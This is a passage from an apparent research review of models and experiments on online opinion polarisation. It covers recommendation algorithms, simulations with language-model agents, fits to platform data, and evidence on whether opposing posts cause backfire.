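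A small example suggests why. Suppose 60 per cent of agents hold one opinion and 40 per cent the other, everyone can meet everyone, and the filter hides 70 per cent of disagreeing neighbours. Members of the larger camp then disagree with 17 per cent of the neighbours they can see, and members of the smaller camp with 31 per cent. If every agent copies one visible neighbour, about 10 per cent of the population leaves the larger camp and 12 per cent leaves the smaller one, so the larger camp grows. Without the filter, 24 per cent of the population would leave each camp, and the two flows would balance. Two loosely connected communities can each settle on their own majority opinion in this way.

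Under the majority rule without a filter, members of the smaller camp see that 60 per cent of their neighbours disagree with them, so they switch sides. With the filter, they see only 31 per cent disagreeing and keep their opinion. The filter thus protects the minority when people respond to the overall balance of opinion, although it strengthens the majority when they respond to one person at a time.

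### Recommendations and reposts

In *Segregation Before Polarization*, Zhao, Sasahara and Chen compared two algorithms for recommending posts to 500 simulated agents. The opinion-based algorithm recommended the posts closest to the agent's own opinion, while the structure-based algorithm recommended posts from accounts that shared the most contacts with the agent. Each agent followed about 15 accounts and also saw ten recommended posts. It moved toward the average of all posts within 0.45 of its own opinion. Sometimes it unfollowed an account it disagreed with and followed one whose recommended post it liked.

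The recommendation algorithm mainly affected whether the network or opinions split first. When influence and unfollowing were about equally strong, opinion-based recommendations tended to divide the network into like-minded groups before opinions had moved far apart. With structure-based recommendations, opinions usually split first. Someone who measured only opinions would therefore notice the division later under the opinion-based algorithm, after many ties between groups had disappeared.

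When the network separated first, runs without reposts almost always ended in consensus, but a substantial share of runs with reposts ended with two or more opinion groups. A repost can carry an opinion that its reader rejects even when the reader agrees with the account that shared it, so the reader may unfollow a like-minded account. In runs where separation came first, agents replaced accounts 34 per cent more often when reposting was possible.

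Reposting had a similar effect in the model by Oliveira and colleagues, which includes repulsion. Since Zhao and colleagues used bounded confidence instead, the effect does not seem to depend on repulsion.

Zhao and colleagues propose that platforms change their algorithms as a debate develops. Early on, opinion-based recommendations could guide people toward a shared position, provided the platform also made reposts less visible. Later, recommendations based on shared contacts could introduce new connections. They base this proposal on results for a single level of tolerance, 0.45, and call for tests with real data.

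Recommendations based on shared contacts can also break a network apart. In *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks*, Veider, Jäger and Tang simulated 100 agents with yes-or-no opinions. At each step, a random agent either copies a neighbour's opinion or replaces one of its ties with a tie to an agent who shares its opinion. One rule allows a new tie to any such agent, while the other allows only a friend of a friend. The researchers ran each setting 500 times.

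When agents changed ties often and could choose from the whole network, the network usually split into two groups of similar size. With friend-of-a-friend links, it broke into many small groups and isolated agents. In networks that began with tightly knit neighbourhoods, the most common group size was only about eight. This fragmentation may be because friend-of-a-friend links let an agent reach only others near it in the network, so once the last tie between two groups disappears, no member of either group can create a new one. When agents can choose from the whole network, two like-minded groups that have lost contact can still reconnect.

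In the main runs, agents always chose like-minded contacts. In other versions, some new ties went to agents with the opposite opinion. Even when only one new tie in ten was of this kind, linking agents to friends of friends left most of them isolated and still produced more echo chambers than letting agents choose contacts freely. BC would not show this difference because it does not distinguish two large echo chambers from a dozen small ones with the same two views.

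Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, mixed the two kinds of recommendation. The probability that agent i receives agent j as its new contact is

ρ × H_ij + (1 - ρ) × S_ij

H is larger when the two opinions are closer, and S is larger when the agents share more contacts. The weight ρ runs from 0, for shared contacts only, to 1, for opinions only. β for opinions and η for shared contacts determine how strongly the algorithm favours the most similar candidates. In every round, each agent accepts one recommendation and drops a random existing tie. Opinions then change through mutual reinforcement, as in the model by Baumann and colleagues. When new ties were random, these settings always led to agreement, so the recommendations caused any lasting division.

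The population split if the algorithm gave enough weight to either similar opinions or shared contacts. Recommendations based mainly on opinion typically produced two groups of similar size with no ties between them. Those based mainly on shared contacts produced one large group and many small opposing ones, similar to the fragmentation Veider and colleagues found.

The network stayed connected when the algorithm strongly favoured similar opinions but gave a quarter to a half of the weight to a weak preference for shared contacts. Both sides remained, and their opinions were less extreme than with other weights. Dantas Franco and colleagues conclude that a small amount of structural similarity, meaning shared contacts, can counteract the polarising effect of like-mindedness.

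Opinions were most moderate when the preference for shared contacts was weak, with η below 0.4. If η is 0.3, someone with four shared contacts is only about 1.5 times as likely to be recommended as someone with one, and if η is 0, shared contacts make no difference. Part of the benefit may therefore come from adding nearly random contacts to a like-minded feed. This would explain why shared contacts hold the network together in this case but break it up when they are the only source of new ties.

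### Agents run by language models

All these models reduce a post to a number, so a polite post and an insulting one have the same effect if their numbers match. Since about 2023, researchers have also built agents from large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The program describes a person to the language model, shows it a post and asks how that person would respond. The researcher doesn't have to write a formula for influence, but as a result doesn't know exactly what rule the agents follow.

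*Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi et al., 2026) used this method to test recommendations. It simulated 100 agents discussing remote work. Each agent had a level of stubbornness and one of 11 opinions between -1 and +1, which the program translated into words. At each of 200 steps, one agent wrote a post, and the language model then set the new opinion of every agent who received it. Agents remembered nothing from earlier steps except their current opinion.

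The researchers compared a network without recommendations to networks where they either added 200 ties before the run started or showed each post to four agents who were not connected to its author. They chose the extra contacts either by how many neighbours the agents shared or by a score that combined closeness in the network with similarity of opinion.

Polarisation here is the variance of opinions, which is 1/3 when opinions are spread evenly and 1 when half the agents are at each end. Over ten runs, it averaged 0.64 without recommendations, so opinions were already widely divided. Each of the four recommendation methods raised it by a statistically significant amount, between 0.05 and 0.12.

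Recommendations also made agents read more, because they added 200 ties to a starting network of about 250, an increase of 80 per cent. When the researchers stopped each run with recommendations at the number of exposures reached without them, after 113 steps on average, polarisation was between 0.68 and 0.72, and the gap shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08. With only ten runs and large differences between them, the smallest gaps could easily be due to chance. As with the reception rules discussed earlier, the number of posts people receive can affect the outcome separately from whose posts they are. Very large numbers of recommendations sometimes reduced polarisation, possibly because they brought more agents into contact with people who disagreed.

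### The reaction curve of language-model agents

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues also measured how three language models react to a single post. They tried every combination of sender's opinion, recipient's opinion and stubbornness, with ten repetitions. The results can be compared with the linear rule used by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, in which an agent moves toward a post at distance d with probability 1 - d/2 and otherwise moves away.

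The table compares three figures. The linear rule's figures are calculated for the same 11 opinions, assuming that every pair of sender and recipient is equally likely and that each post expresses its sender's opinion. They include agents already at the end of the scale, who cannot become more extreme.

| Reaction | Linear rule | DeepSeek | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves further to its own side after a post from the other side | 44% | 27% | 40% | 31% |
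| Becomes more extreme after a more moderate post from its own side | 10% | 18% | 23% | 22% |
| Changes at all when the distance is 2 | 0% | 17% | 24% | 8% |

Backfire, in which a recipient responds to an opposing post by moving further to its own side, was less common with the language models than with the linear rule. Excluding recipients already at an end of the opinion scale would put the comparable figure for the linear rule at 55 per cent and widen the difference. The language models' rate of between a quarter and two-fifths is still high for agents whose instructions did not mention backfire. Finding out whether people react this way requires experiments.

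Language-model agents also often kept the same opinion after receiving a post, whereas under the linear rule almost every post moves its recipient by 0.1, except at the ends of the scale. The agents were most likely to change their opinion when the post was 0.4 to 0.6 away from it, less likely when the post was closer, and least likely when it was far away. This falls between bounded confidence, where distant posts have no effect, and repulsion, where they have a strong one. If agents react less to posts close to their own opinion, groups that agree should stay together more firmly than in the model by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, where every post shifts members' opinions.

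At a distance of 2, the sender and recipient are at opposite ends of the scale, so a recipient who changes can only move toward the sender. The linear rule never allows this, but the language models made this move in 8 to 24 per cent of cases. A few agents would therefore leave even the most extreme camps after reading their opponents' posts.

Wording also mattered. When the researchers added a dismissive sentence to a post about remote work, the average movement of disagreeing recipients toward the sender fell from 0.23 to 0.06, and the share who moved that way fell from 53 to 27 per cent. Language-model agents could therefore recognise when someone shares an item to criticise it, which agents in the numerical model cannot do.

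The language models also had biases that no theory of influence predicts. Whatever the sender's view, DeepSeek moved opinions on remote work down and GPT-4.1-mini moved them up, on average by 0.02 to 0.03 per post. These small shifts could add up over many posts.

### Like-minded ties without engagement ranking

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, studied whom agents follow. They gave each of 500 agents the age, income, religion and party of a respondent to an American election survey. Over 10,000 steps, agents could write posts about news stories, repost others' posts and follow new accounts. The agents' parties did not change, so the simulation concerned ties between agents rather than changes of opinion.

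The researchers measured division with the E-I index, which subtracts the share of ties within groups from the share of ties between groups. It runs from -1, when all ties are within groups, to +1, when all are between them. Over five runs, the index averaged -0.84, which means about 92 per cent of ties connected members of the same party. A tenth of the users had 75 to 80 per cent of all followers.

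Larooij and Törnberg say that these patterns arose without a recommendation algorithm. This is not quite accurate, because half of each timeline consisted of posts from accounts the user did not follow, and posts with many reposts were more likely to appear in that half. They also tested a version that showed the newest posts from unfollowed accounts instead. Followers were then spread much more evenly across accounts, but the division between parties did not decrease, so ranking by popularity was not what divided them.

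The other changes had little effect on the division. Showing agents more posts from the other party made almost no difference, because they still engaged mainly with others like themselves. Favouring posts with signs of empathy and reasoning worked best, but it raised the share of ties between parties only from about 8 to 13 per cent.

These agents never unfollowed anyone and had no rule to prefer their own party. In the model by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, by contrast, division comes from agents dropping ties. Like-minded networks can therefore arise through either forming or breaking ties. An algorithm that protects existing ties between opponents would help prevent breakups but do little about which new ties people form.

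The weakness of the result is that the preference for one's own party comes from the language model. If the model makes agents more partisan than real people when choosing whom to follow, the simulation will exaggerate the division in every version of the platform, and any change to the feed will look ineffective.

### Whether such agents can stand in for people

Some comparisons with people are encouraging. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes a simulation with 13,835 agents that read real posts from X. Adding verified news to their feeds increased their engagement with news, as it had in a comparable study with human participants, and the effect was similar in size relative to the amount of news added. Moving news to the top of the feed worked better than adding more of it. The comparison with people covered only the added news,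 and it measured engagement, which is easier to predict than how a population's opinions will develop over thousands of interactions.

Findings on opinion change vary. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), groups of agents running on DeepSeek V3 or Qwen2.5 closely followed DeGroot's averaging model, while agents running on Mistral Large fitted the classical models less well. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025) reports overall shifts comparable to those of an established averaging model, but opinions jumped suddenly instead of changing gradually. According to the review of earlier work in *Agent-based Modeling* (2026), one team's agents drifted toward consensus unless the researchers induced confirmation bias, while another team saw polarisation in networks that thousands of agents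 had formed themselves.

The most direct test compares the same discussions among people and agents. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recruited American participants and analysed 697 groups of four, each discussing one of 107 controversial topics. Participants privately rated their opinion on a six-point scale, talked to each of the other three in turn, and then rated it again. The researchers also built an agent for each participant from that person's background, initial opinion and first post, and had the agents hold the same discussions.

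By the end, the twins agreed with each other much more than the people did. Training three language models on some of the human conversations reduced this excess agreement, even for groups and topics absent from the training data, but differences in how individuals changed their minds remained. Simulations using agents without this training may therefore underestimate how much disagreement remains after conversation. The discussions involved four people and lasted under half an hour, so they test how participants react to each other's arguments but provide little evidence about large networks.

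The excess agreement may arise partly because language models produce too little variety. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) cites evidence that they tend toward the most probable answers and differ less from one another than people do. This matters for modelling polarisation because, in the runs with stubborn users, 2 per cent of the population could determine whether everyone else split. A simulation in which every agent behaves like an average person would leave those users out.

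Small design changes can also alter the results. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The agents' instructions described the same strategic personality in either a paragraph or a bulleted list. Agents using GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often when given the list, while the format changed cooperation by only about 1 point for agents using DeepSeek-V3.2.

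The same researchers simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions about regulating AI. Doubling the number of recommended posts from five to ten raised the share of interactions between like-minded agents from 54 to 57 per cent. Changing how much the agents remembered had no significant effect. Starting with slightly more ties between like-minded agents raised the share from 46 to 54 per cent, so that most interactions were no longer between opposing sides. The starting network could matter among real people too, so this last result need not be a flaw. The bulleted list is more worrying because it has no role in any social theory.

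Critics also object to how researchers have checked these simulations. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) cites a review in which 22 of 35 studies relied mainly on whether the agents' behaviour seemed believable. An agent can write a convincing angry reply for reasons unrelated to why people get angry, so it may not respond to a new kind of feed as people would. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) makes the same objection. Veider and colleagues chose a simple numerical model partly because they think language models' hidden training biases make them poorly suited to isolating the causes of opinion change.

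Defenders can reply that every method is sensitive to its assumptions. The numerical models in this section give conflicting results on whether hearing from opponents divides people, and their formulas were chosen largely for convenience. Ye and colleagues accept the point but note that other fields have developed standard checks for this sensitivity. They propose that the amount of checking should depend on the claim. A simulation used to suggest a hypothesis needs little, one used to explain polarisation needs more, and one used to recommend a change to a platform needs the most.

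By this standard, the results on recommendations are still hypotheses. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues repeated their experiment with other topics, networks and language models and found broadly similar patterns. Larooij and Törnberg got the same general results for their basic platform with two other language models. But Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues used the same prompt templates in every condition, so a change of wording like the one in the Prisoner's Dilemma could still alter their reaction curve and therefore the effect of the recommendations.

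## Comparison with opinion data from real platforms

Researchers can test a simulation by drawing the neighbour map for a real platform and checking whether the simulated map looks the same. They first have to estimate users' opinions, usually from the news outlets that users link to.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues made this comparison with three networks of American Twitter users who had discussed Obamacare, gun control or abortion. The data came from *Political Discourse on Social Media* (Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues, 2018). For each topic, the researchers took the week around a news event in 2015 or 2016 and kept users who had tweeted about the topic at least five times that week. They then collected these users' tweets and recorded who followed whom.

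*Echo Chambers on Social Media* (Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues, 2020) analysed the same three topics by scoring news outlets from -1 (extreme left) to +1 (extreme right). A user's opinion is the average score of the outlets they link to. Someone who links twice to an outlet at -0.6 and once to an outlet at +0.3 gets an opinion of -0.3.

| Topic | Users | Follow ties | Follows per user | BC | Balance |
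|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obamacare | 8,703 | 3,797,871 | 436 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Gun control | 3,963 | 1,053,275 | 266 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Abortion | 7,401 | 2,330,276 | 315 | 0.60 | 0.91 |

Garimella and colleagues list 7,506 users for gun control and 3,995 for abortion, almost the reverse of the figures in the table, so one of the papers may have swapped the two labels.

BC on Twitter was similar to BC in the simulations with unfollowing. Ferraz de Arruda's team give the example of the echo chambers that formed under uniform posting and type II reception at φ = 1.47. The two sides were less equal in size on Twitter than in the simulation, and the abortion network came closest.

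The simulated and real data therefore match in BC, more roughly in balance, and in how the map looks. A BC of 0.60 is weak evidence for any particular setting, because uniform posting with fixed friendships and type II reception at φ = 0 also gives about 0.6 by calculation, although its map would show no echo chambers. The comparison used no data on how opinions had changed or on what Twitter's algorithm did. Garimella and colleagues knew what each user's followed accounts had posted, but not which of those posts the user saw. The real users also followed hundreds of others in the same network, whereas simulated agents had about eight friends. Ferraz de Arruda's team also treated one-way follows as mutual.

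A more serious problem is that the Twitter opinions are averages of what users shared, while agents in the model can share items far from their own opinions. Under uniform posting, every agent's posts average about 0, whatever its opinion, so measuring the simulated echo chambers the way Twitter was measured would make all the agents look like centrists. Under polarised posting, agents at +1 and -1 share the same mix of items, so their posts also average 0. Under similarity posting, an agent at +1 shares items that average about +0.70. The links that real users shared divided into two camps, so these users were not passing on a random mix of items, as agents do in the simulation said to resemble them.

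### Three models and four platforms

Valensise and colleagues replaced comparison by eye with a systematic search. They used maps that Cinelli and colleagues had made of Facebook users discussing vaccines, Twitter users discussing abortion, and Reddit and Gab users discussing politics or news. Facebook and Twitter each had two opposed camps. Reddit had a single left-leaning group, and Gab, a platform popular with the far right, had a single right-leaning one.

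Valensise's team fitted three models to these maps: the posting-and-reception model, the one by Baumann and colleagues, and their own. In their model, the algorithm shows users only friends whose opinions fall within a certain range. It can shift this range toward the nearer extreme, and it strengthens users' ties to friends inside the range and weakens their other ties. The team ran this model with 900 combinations of settings, compared each resulting map with each platform's map, and applied the same procedure to the other two models.

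They scored each comparison with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions are from their average. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. For example, the divergence between a map with half the users in each of two corners and a map with everyone in one of those corners is about 0.31.

The posting-and-reception model fitted Reddit and Twitter better than it fitted Facebook and Gab. On Reddit and Twitter, it fitted best with φ in a fairly narrow range, and the choice between type I and type II reception mattered less. Unfollowing was essential to a good fit. The model by Baumann and colleagues fitted well except on Facebook, where it could not reproduce the extreme camps. Valensise and colleagues report that their model captured extreme polarisation best, but no model fitted all four platforms.

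The starting opinions explain part of the success of the model by Valensise and colleagues, who let the initial distribution vary along with the other settings. For Reddit and Gab, the initial distribution mattered most. A simulation that starts with opinions similar to Reddit's needs little social influence to end with them.

Differences between platforms are also hard to attribute to algorithms, because the maps measure different things. On Facebook, opinions came from likes on posts by pages for or against vaccines, and two users counted as connected if they had commented on the same post, even if they were arguing. On Twitter, connections were follows, and on Reddit they were replies. Cinelli and colleagues also compared Facebook and Reddit on the same topic, news, and again found more separation on Facebook. They suggest that Facebook's feed algorithm may contribute, but the platforms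 differ in many other ways.

### Many settings that fit the same map

For every platform, Valensise and colleagues found many settings that fitted the data almost equally well, a problem they call degeneracy. They therefore examined the best 5 per cent of settings instead of only the best one.

For the posting-and-reception model on Reddit, this group included all three posting rules. Polarised posting was the most common, and uniform and similarity posting appeared about equally often. The fit therefore does not show whether Reddit users share things to criticise them, share only what they like, or share everything they come across.

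The uncertainty about posting matters when using the fitted model to choose an algorithm. The same algorithm can produce echo chambers under uniform posting and consensus under similarity posting, so two versions of the model could match Reddit's current map equally well but predict opposite effects from a change to the feed.

The model by Baumann and colleagues and the posting-and-reception model both reproduced Twitter's two camps reasonably well, which makes it hard to choose between them. Contact with opponents moderates people in the first model but can divide them in the second, so a platform's decision about whether to show users more opposing posts would depend on which model it used.

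The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) says that researchers build many models only to show that a few principles are enough to produce a pattern such as polarisation. It distinguishes calibration (estimating a model's settings from data) from validation (testing its predictions). In *Voter model can accurately predict individual opinions in online populations*, Vendeville (2025) makes a related criticism of studies that search for the best-fitting settings, including the one by Valensise's team. Ideally, researchers would also test the fitted model on different but comparable data.

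Vendeville avoided the search by using a model with no adjustable settings. Each user repeatedly copies the opinion of someone they retweet, while the accounts of political parties and related groups never change theirs. On data from the 2017 French presidential election, the model identified the party of 92.5 per cent of users.

The model's high accuracy does not show that users acquired their opinions by copying, because people may retweet a party they already support. About 73 per cent of users had retweeted a political account directly. For these users, choosing the party they retweeted most was almost as accurate as the model (95.1 per cent compared with 96.2 per cent). Accuracy also depends on the type of connection. When Vendeville used mentions instead of retweets, the model identified only 2 per cent of National Front supporters, perhaps because people often mention opponents to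 attack them.

### Opinions followed over time

Data on how opinions change over time can rule out models that reproduce the final distribution of opinions through the wrong process. *D-MODD* (Achitouv, Chavalarias and Fournier-S'niehotta, 2026) tracks 691,993 Twitter users who discussed climate change in 2022. It builds 50 retweet networks, each covering three weeks and starting one week after the one before. An algorithm then places every user on a scale where known supporters of climate action centre on +2 and known deniers on -2.

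Users who had moved away from the middle of their camp tended to drift back toward it, while those near 0 tended to drift toward one side or the other. Positions also fluctuated least near the two camps. Achitouv and colleagues built an equation from these average drifts and fluctuations, and simulations using it closely reproduced how users moved from one period to the next.

The match is close partly because the researchers estimated the equation from the same movements. Measurement error could also explain some of the drift. If a user's opinion never changes but one estimate is by chance too far from the camp, the next estimate will probably be closer. The algorithm had also learned to separate the two sides, which may have made the camps look more distinct. However, the positions agreed with a language model's reading of users' own tweets in 96 per cent of 576 clear cases, and the pattern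 was similar with other time periods.

The results show how users' opinions move, but not why. The calculation for polarised posting with fixed friendships predicts drift away from the centre and toward two camps, and so does the model by Baumann and colleagues, in which like-minded people reinforce each other's opinions. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know which posts users received before their opinions moved.

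Predicting later opinions is a harder test. Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026), in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, tried it with the European Social Survey, which interviews people every two years. They fitted four models, including Hegselmann and Krause's, to earlier waves and used them to predict later ones. They compared each model's error with the error from assuming that nothing would change:

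explained variance = 1 - (model's error / no-change error)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and a model that predicts no better than assuming no change scores 0. If assuming no change gives an error of 0.05 and the model's error is 0.04, the score is 0.2.

On six questions, including attitudes to immigration in Britain and satisfaction with democracy in Finland, scores were close to 0. No model consistently beat the assumption that opinions would not change. The fitted parameters typically kept opinions from changing, for example by setting the confidence limit so low that agents ignored everyone else. The fitting procedure had worked on artificial data generated by the models, provided that opinions changed enough and the data were not too noisy, so a faulty parameter search is unlikely to explain the failure.

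The survey interviews different people each time and does not record their friendships or what they read online. Moor-Smith and Carpentras also did not test the posting-and-reception model, so their results do not refute it. But the results do show that a model that produces realistic-looking camps may still predict change poorly.

### Echo chambers within and between platforms

Recent measurements give clearer evidence that like-minded networks exist than of what causes them. *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks* (Luan, Ancona and colleagues, 2026) compared networks from Reddit and Twitter with randomised versions in which users had the same number of ties but to different people. In two reply networks, one about American politics and one about COVID-19, the people a user replied to held a narrower range of opinions than in the randomised versions. The difference was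 about 0.6 standard deviations, a moderate effect.

The clustering was stronger in Twitter follower networks on contentious topics such as abortion and gun control. Luan and colleagues attribute this to both the stronger ties and the more divided topics. They cannot fully separate the two effects with their data, because the reply networks covered other subjects and the researchers estimated opinions differently. The analysis also records only whether two users interacted, not how often, so it does not show how much of a user's reading came from each side.

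Sorting also occurs between platforms. *Ideological Fragmentation of the Social Media Ecosystem* (2024) examined 117 million posts about the 2020 American election on nine platforms. Users of alternative platforms such as Gab and Parler were more politically uniform than users of mainstream ones. The study calls such platforms "echo platforms" because the like-minded group is the whole user base rather than a cluster within it.

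*Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* (Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2026) compares platforms during the 2020 and 2024 elections. In 2024, Bluesky's users leaned strongly left and Truth Social's leaned far right. On X, formerly Twitter, the share of left-leaning users had fallen and the share of right-leaning users had risen, which made the two groups more equal in size. The news sources that attracted engagement on Bluesky in 2024 were more similar to those on Twitter in 2020 (0.61, where 1 means identical) than those on X in 2024 were (0.48).

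Few users who stayed on Twitter changed sides. Among 6,786 people active during both elections, 96 per cent of left-leaning users and 87 per cent of right-leaning users remained on the same side. Random variation in the links they shared would have produced 91 and 88 per cent, so only the left-leaning group was more stable than expected. These figures exclude users who had left the platform. Di Martino and colleagues also had much less Twitter data for 2024 than for 2020, and say their data do not support strong claims about what caused the sorting.

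Departures can change a platform's measured polarisation even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a platform has 700 users at -0.6 and 300 at +0.6, which gives a balance of 0.43. If 400 of the left-leaning users move elsewhere, balance rises to 1, although the remaining users' opinions are unchanged. Agents in the posting-and-reception model can unfollow a friend but cannot leave the network. A researcher who fitted the model to maps from before and after such a migration would therefore have to attribute the difference to posting, reception or unfollowing, and could wrongly conclude that the platform's algorithm had changed.

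## Experiments on how people react to opposing posts

Researchers can rarely use platform data to link what a user saw to a later change of opinion, but they can do so in experiments, where they decide what people read. The results are most relevant to the rule that agents in the model by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tend to move away from distant posts, but also provide some evidence about posting and unfollowing.

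### The Twitter experiment behind the repulsion rule

For repulsion, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues cite a field experiment by Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. The researchers surveyed Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, they offered a random selection $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and other prominent accounts on the opposing side. Participants did not know in advance that the messages would come from the opposing side. They rated ten policy statements on a seven-point scale before and after the month.

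Republicans who received the offer ended 0.12 points more conservative than other Republicans (p = 0.008). Democrats ended 0.02 points more liberal, which could easily be chance (p = 0.45). The backfire effect appeared only among Republicans, and even the difference between the parties is borderline, because the published figures imply a gap in the size of the effect of about 0.10 points, with a standard error of 0.05.

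Bail and colleagues also estimate a much larger effect, 0.60 points, for Republicans who could answer every weekly question about the account's messages. Most of the increase comes from how the estimate is calculated, rather than from closer reading causing more backfire. The method attributes the whole average effect to the people who complied, and only 53 of the 316 Republicans complied fully. Dividing the average effect of 0.12 points by that share gives about 0.7.

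The change of 0.12 points after about 700 messages equals 0.04 on the model's scale from -1 to +1, which is less than half of one step. This difference alone matters little for the model, because its step size was chosen for convenience. A more serious limit is that the researchers did not measure how far each message was from its reader's opinion, so the experiment cannot show where attraction turns into repulsion. They also could not rule out that Republicans were reacting to seeing more politics of any kind, or to hearing from political elites.

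### Looking for the turning point

Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, measured how the distance between two people's opinions affects opinion change. In their first experiment, 89 Dutch sociology students gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned one other person's opinion and then answered again. Over 617 such exchanges, students moved further toward the other opinion when it was further from their own. They did not move away from it, on average, at any distance.

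The second experiment tested whether dislike causes repulsion. Some of the 100 participants learned that their partner had betrayed them in a Prisoner's Dilemma, sent them a stigmatising message or studied a different subject. After these participants saw their partner's opinion, 8.7 per cent of their responses moved away from it, compared with 7.4 per cent when the researchers had not tried to create dislike. However, average liking fell only from 60 to 57 on a scale where 50 is neutral, so most participants still didn't dislike their partner. They also knew nothing about their partner's politics and could assume that the partner was another student. The experiment is good evidence against repulsion caused by distance between opinions alone, but weaker evidence about how partisans react to each other.

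*Polarization on Social Media* (2024) describes an experiment closer to the model's setting. The researchers recruited 199 people in the Netherlands through Facebook advertisements aimed at users with strong political opinions. Participants read posts for or against development aid spending and tax deals with multinationals. On average, their opinions moved toward a post's position unless the two were more than about 80 per cent of the scale apart, and the evidence for repulsion beyond that point was weak. In the model, the turning point is at 50 per cent of the scale, a distance of 1.

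The table converts the fitted curves to the model's scale. Positive numbers are average moves toward the post.

| Distance | Model | Takács and colleagues, first experiment | *Polarization on Social Media*, first study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.06 | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| 1.0 | 0 | +0.21 | +0.08 |
| 1.6 | -0.06 | +0.34 | 0.00 |
| 1.8 | -0.08 | +0.38 | -0.04 |

The direction of the effects matters more than their size. The results of both experiments match the model for posts close to the reader's own opinion, but for distant posts they differ from the model and from each other.

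The large moves in the third column are probably too large. Someone at 95 who reads an opinion at 5 can move at most 5 points away from it but up to 90 points toward it, so careless second answers look like attraction. The Facebook researchers used a statistical method that accounts for the ends of the scale in the second answer, but not in the first. In their follow-up study of 272 participants, those who read posts written by people from the first study changed their opinions about as much as those who read nothing. This shows how noisy such answers are, and it means the follow-up doesn't confirm the curve from the first study.

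### When opposing messages backfire

Later work has found repulsion in particular circumstances. In the first Facebook study, people's reactions to a post depended heavily on its moral language. Strongly right-wing participants were predicted to move away from any argument phrased in terms of harm and fairness, values that appeal more to the left, even if they had mostly agreed with it beforehand. When the language suited their own values, they were predicted to move toward the argument, however far it was from their initial opinion. A week later, the effect of moral language had largely disappeared, but the general tendency to move toward the arguments remained and may have grown.

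Tang, Snijders and Flache (2025), in *An Empirical and Simulation Investigation of Bounded Confidence and Negative Influence*, found repulsion outside the laboratory by following adolescents' friendships and their opinions of rap and hip-hop clothing. Repulsion helped to explain how these opinions changed, whereas the effect of bounded confidence was not statistically significant. But a population simulated with the estimated strength of repulsion polarised only slightly. Taste in clothing can also show which group a person belongs to, so repulsion may be stronger for opinions about clothing than for opinions about policy.

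The speaker's identity also matters. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, a 2025 experiment with about 3,275 people in Britain and the United States, compared counterarguments from different sources. Participants were less polarised after a counterargument from a supporter of their own party than after one from an opponent or a nonpartisan. This comparison between sources doesn't establish that opponents' arguments made anyone more extreme. *Endorsements vs. information*, also from 2025, reports clearer backfire in experiments on COVID-19 messages. Endorsements by partisan figures often lowered people's intention to get vaccinated, and one by Donald Trump polarised responses. Nonpartisan information rarely polarised responses.

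Content from the other side does not always provoke such a reaction, even when it is very partisan. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* (2022) found "scarce boomerang effects", according to its full title. The format of the exchange may also matter. According to the review *Opinion dynamics*, Balietti and colleagues found in 2021 that extended discussions of wealth redistribution brought people's opinions closer together, but short texts did not.

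Overall, recent evidence suggests that people who encounter an opposing view usually move toward it or don't change their opinion. Repulsion, where they move away from it, seems to depend on who is speaking, how they phrase the message and perhaps whether the disagreement is very large. The model makes repulsion depend only on the distance between opinions, so it produces repulsion too often and in the wrong situations.

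### What happens to the model without repulsion

If posts only attracted, the exact balance that keeps the model's distribution flat under uniform posting would fail. An agent at b would move up only when a post lay above it, which has probability (1 - b)/2, so it would drift toward the centre by 0.1 × b per post on average. An agent at +0.8, for example, would move up 10 per cent of the time instead of half.

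The random steps of 0.1 would stop opinions from collapsing to a single point. If V is the variance of opinions around 0, each received post reduces V by 0.2V through the drift and increases it by 0.01 through the random step. The two effects balance when V is 0.05, a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with about 0.6 for a flat distribution. BC would be 0.34, the value for a single bell-shaped peak.

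A weaker form of repulsion gives a similar result. If the probability of attraction still falls linearly but the turning point is at 1.6, as in the first Facebook study, the agent at +0.8 moves up 35 per cent of the time. The baseline distribution again has a single central peak, with a standard deviation of about 0.37. The differences in reception that produced two peaks in the original model would be too small to overcome the pull towards the centre.

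If posts could only attract agents, no posting rule would support camps at the extremes. An agent at +1 receives only posts at or below its own opinion, so they could draw it inward but never hold it in place. The camps could last only if the algorithm stopped posts from reaching them.

*Polarization on Social Media* put its estimated reaction curve into a simulation with 50 agents. Over 10,000 runs, opinions ended closer together when agents could hear from a wider range of others. Repulsion between distant agents was too rare to reverse this. But the simulated agents started with evenly spread opinions, and the paper notes that a population that is already divided may behave differently.

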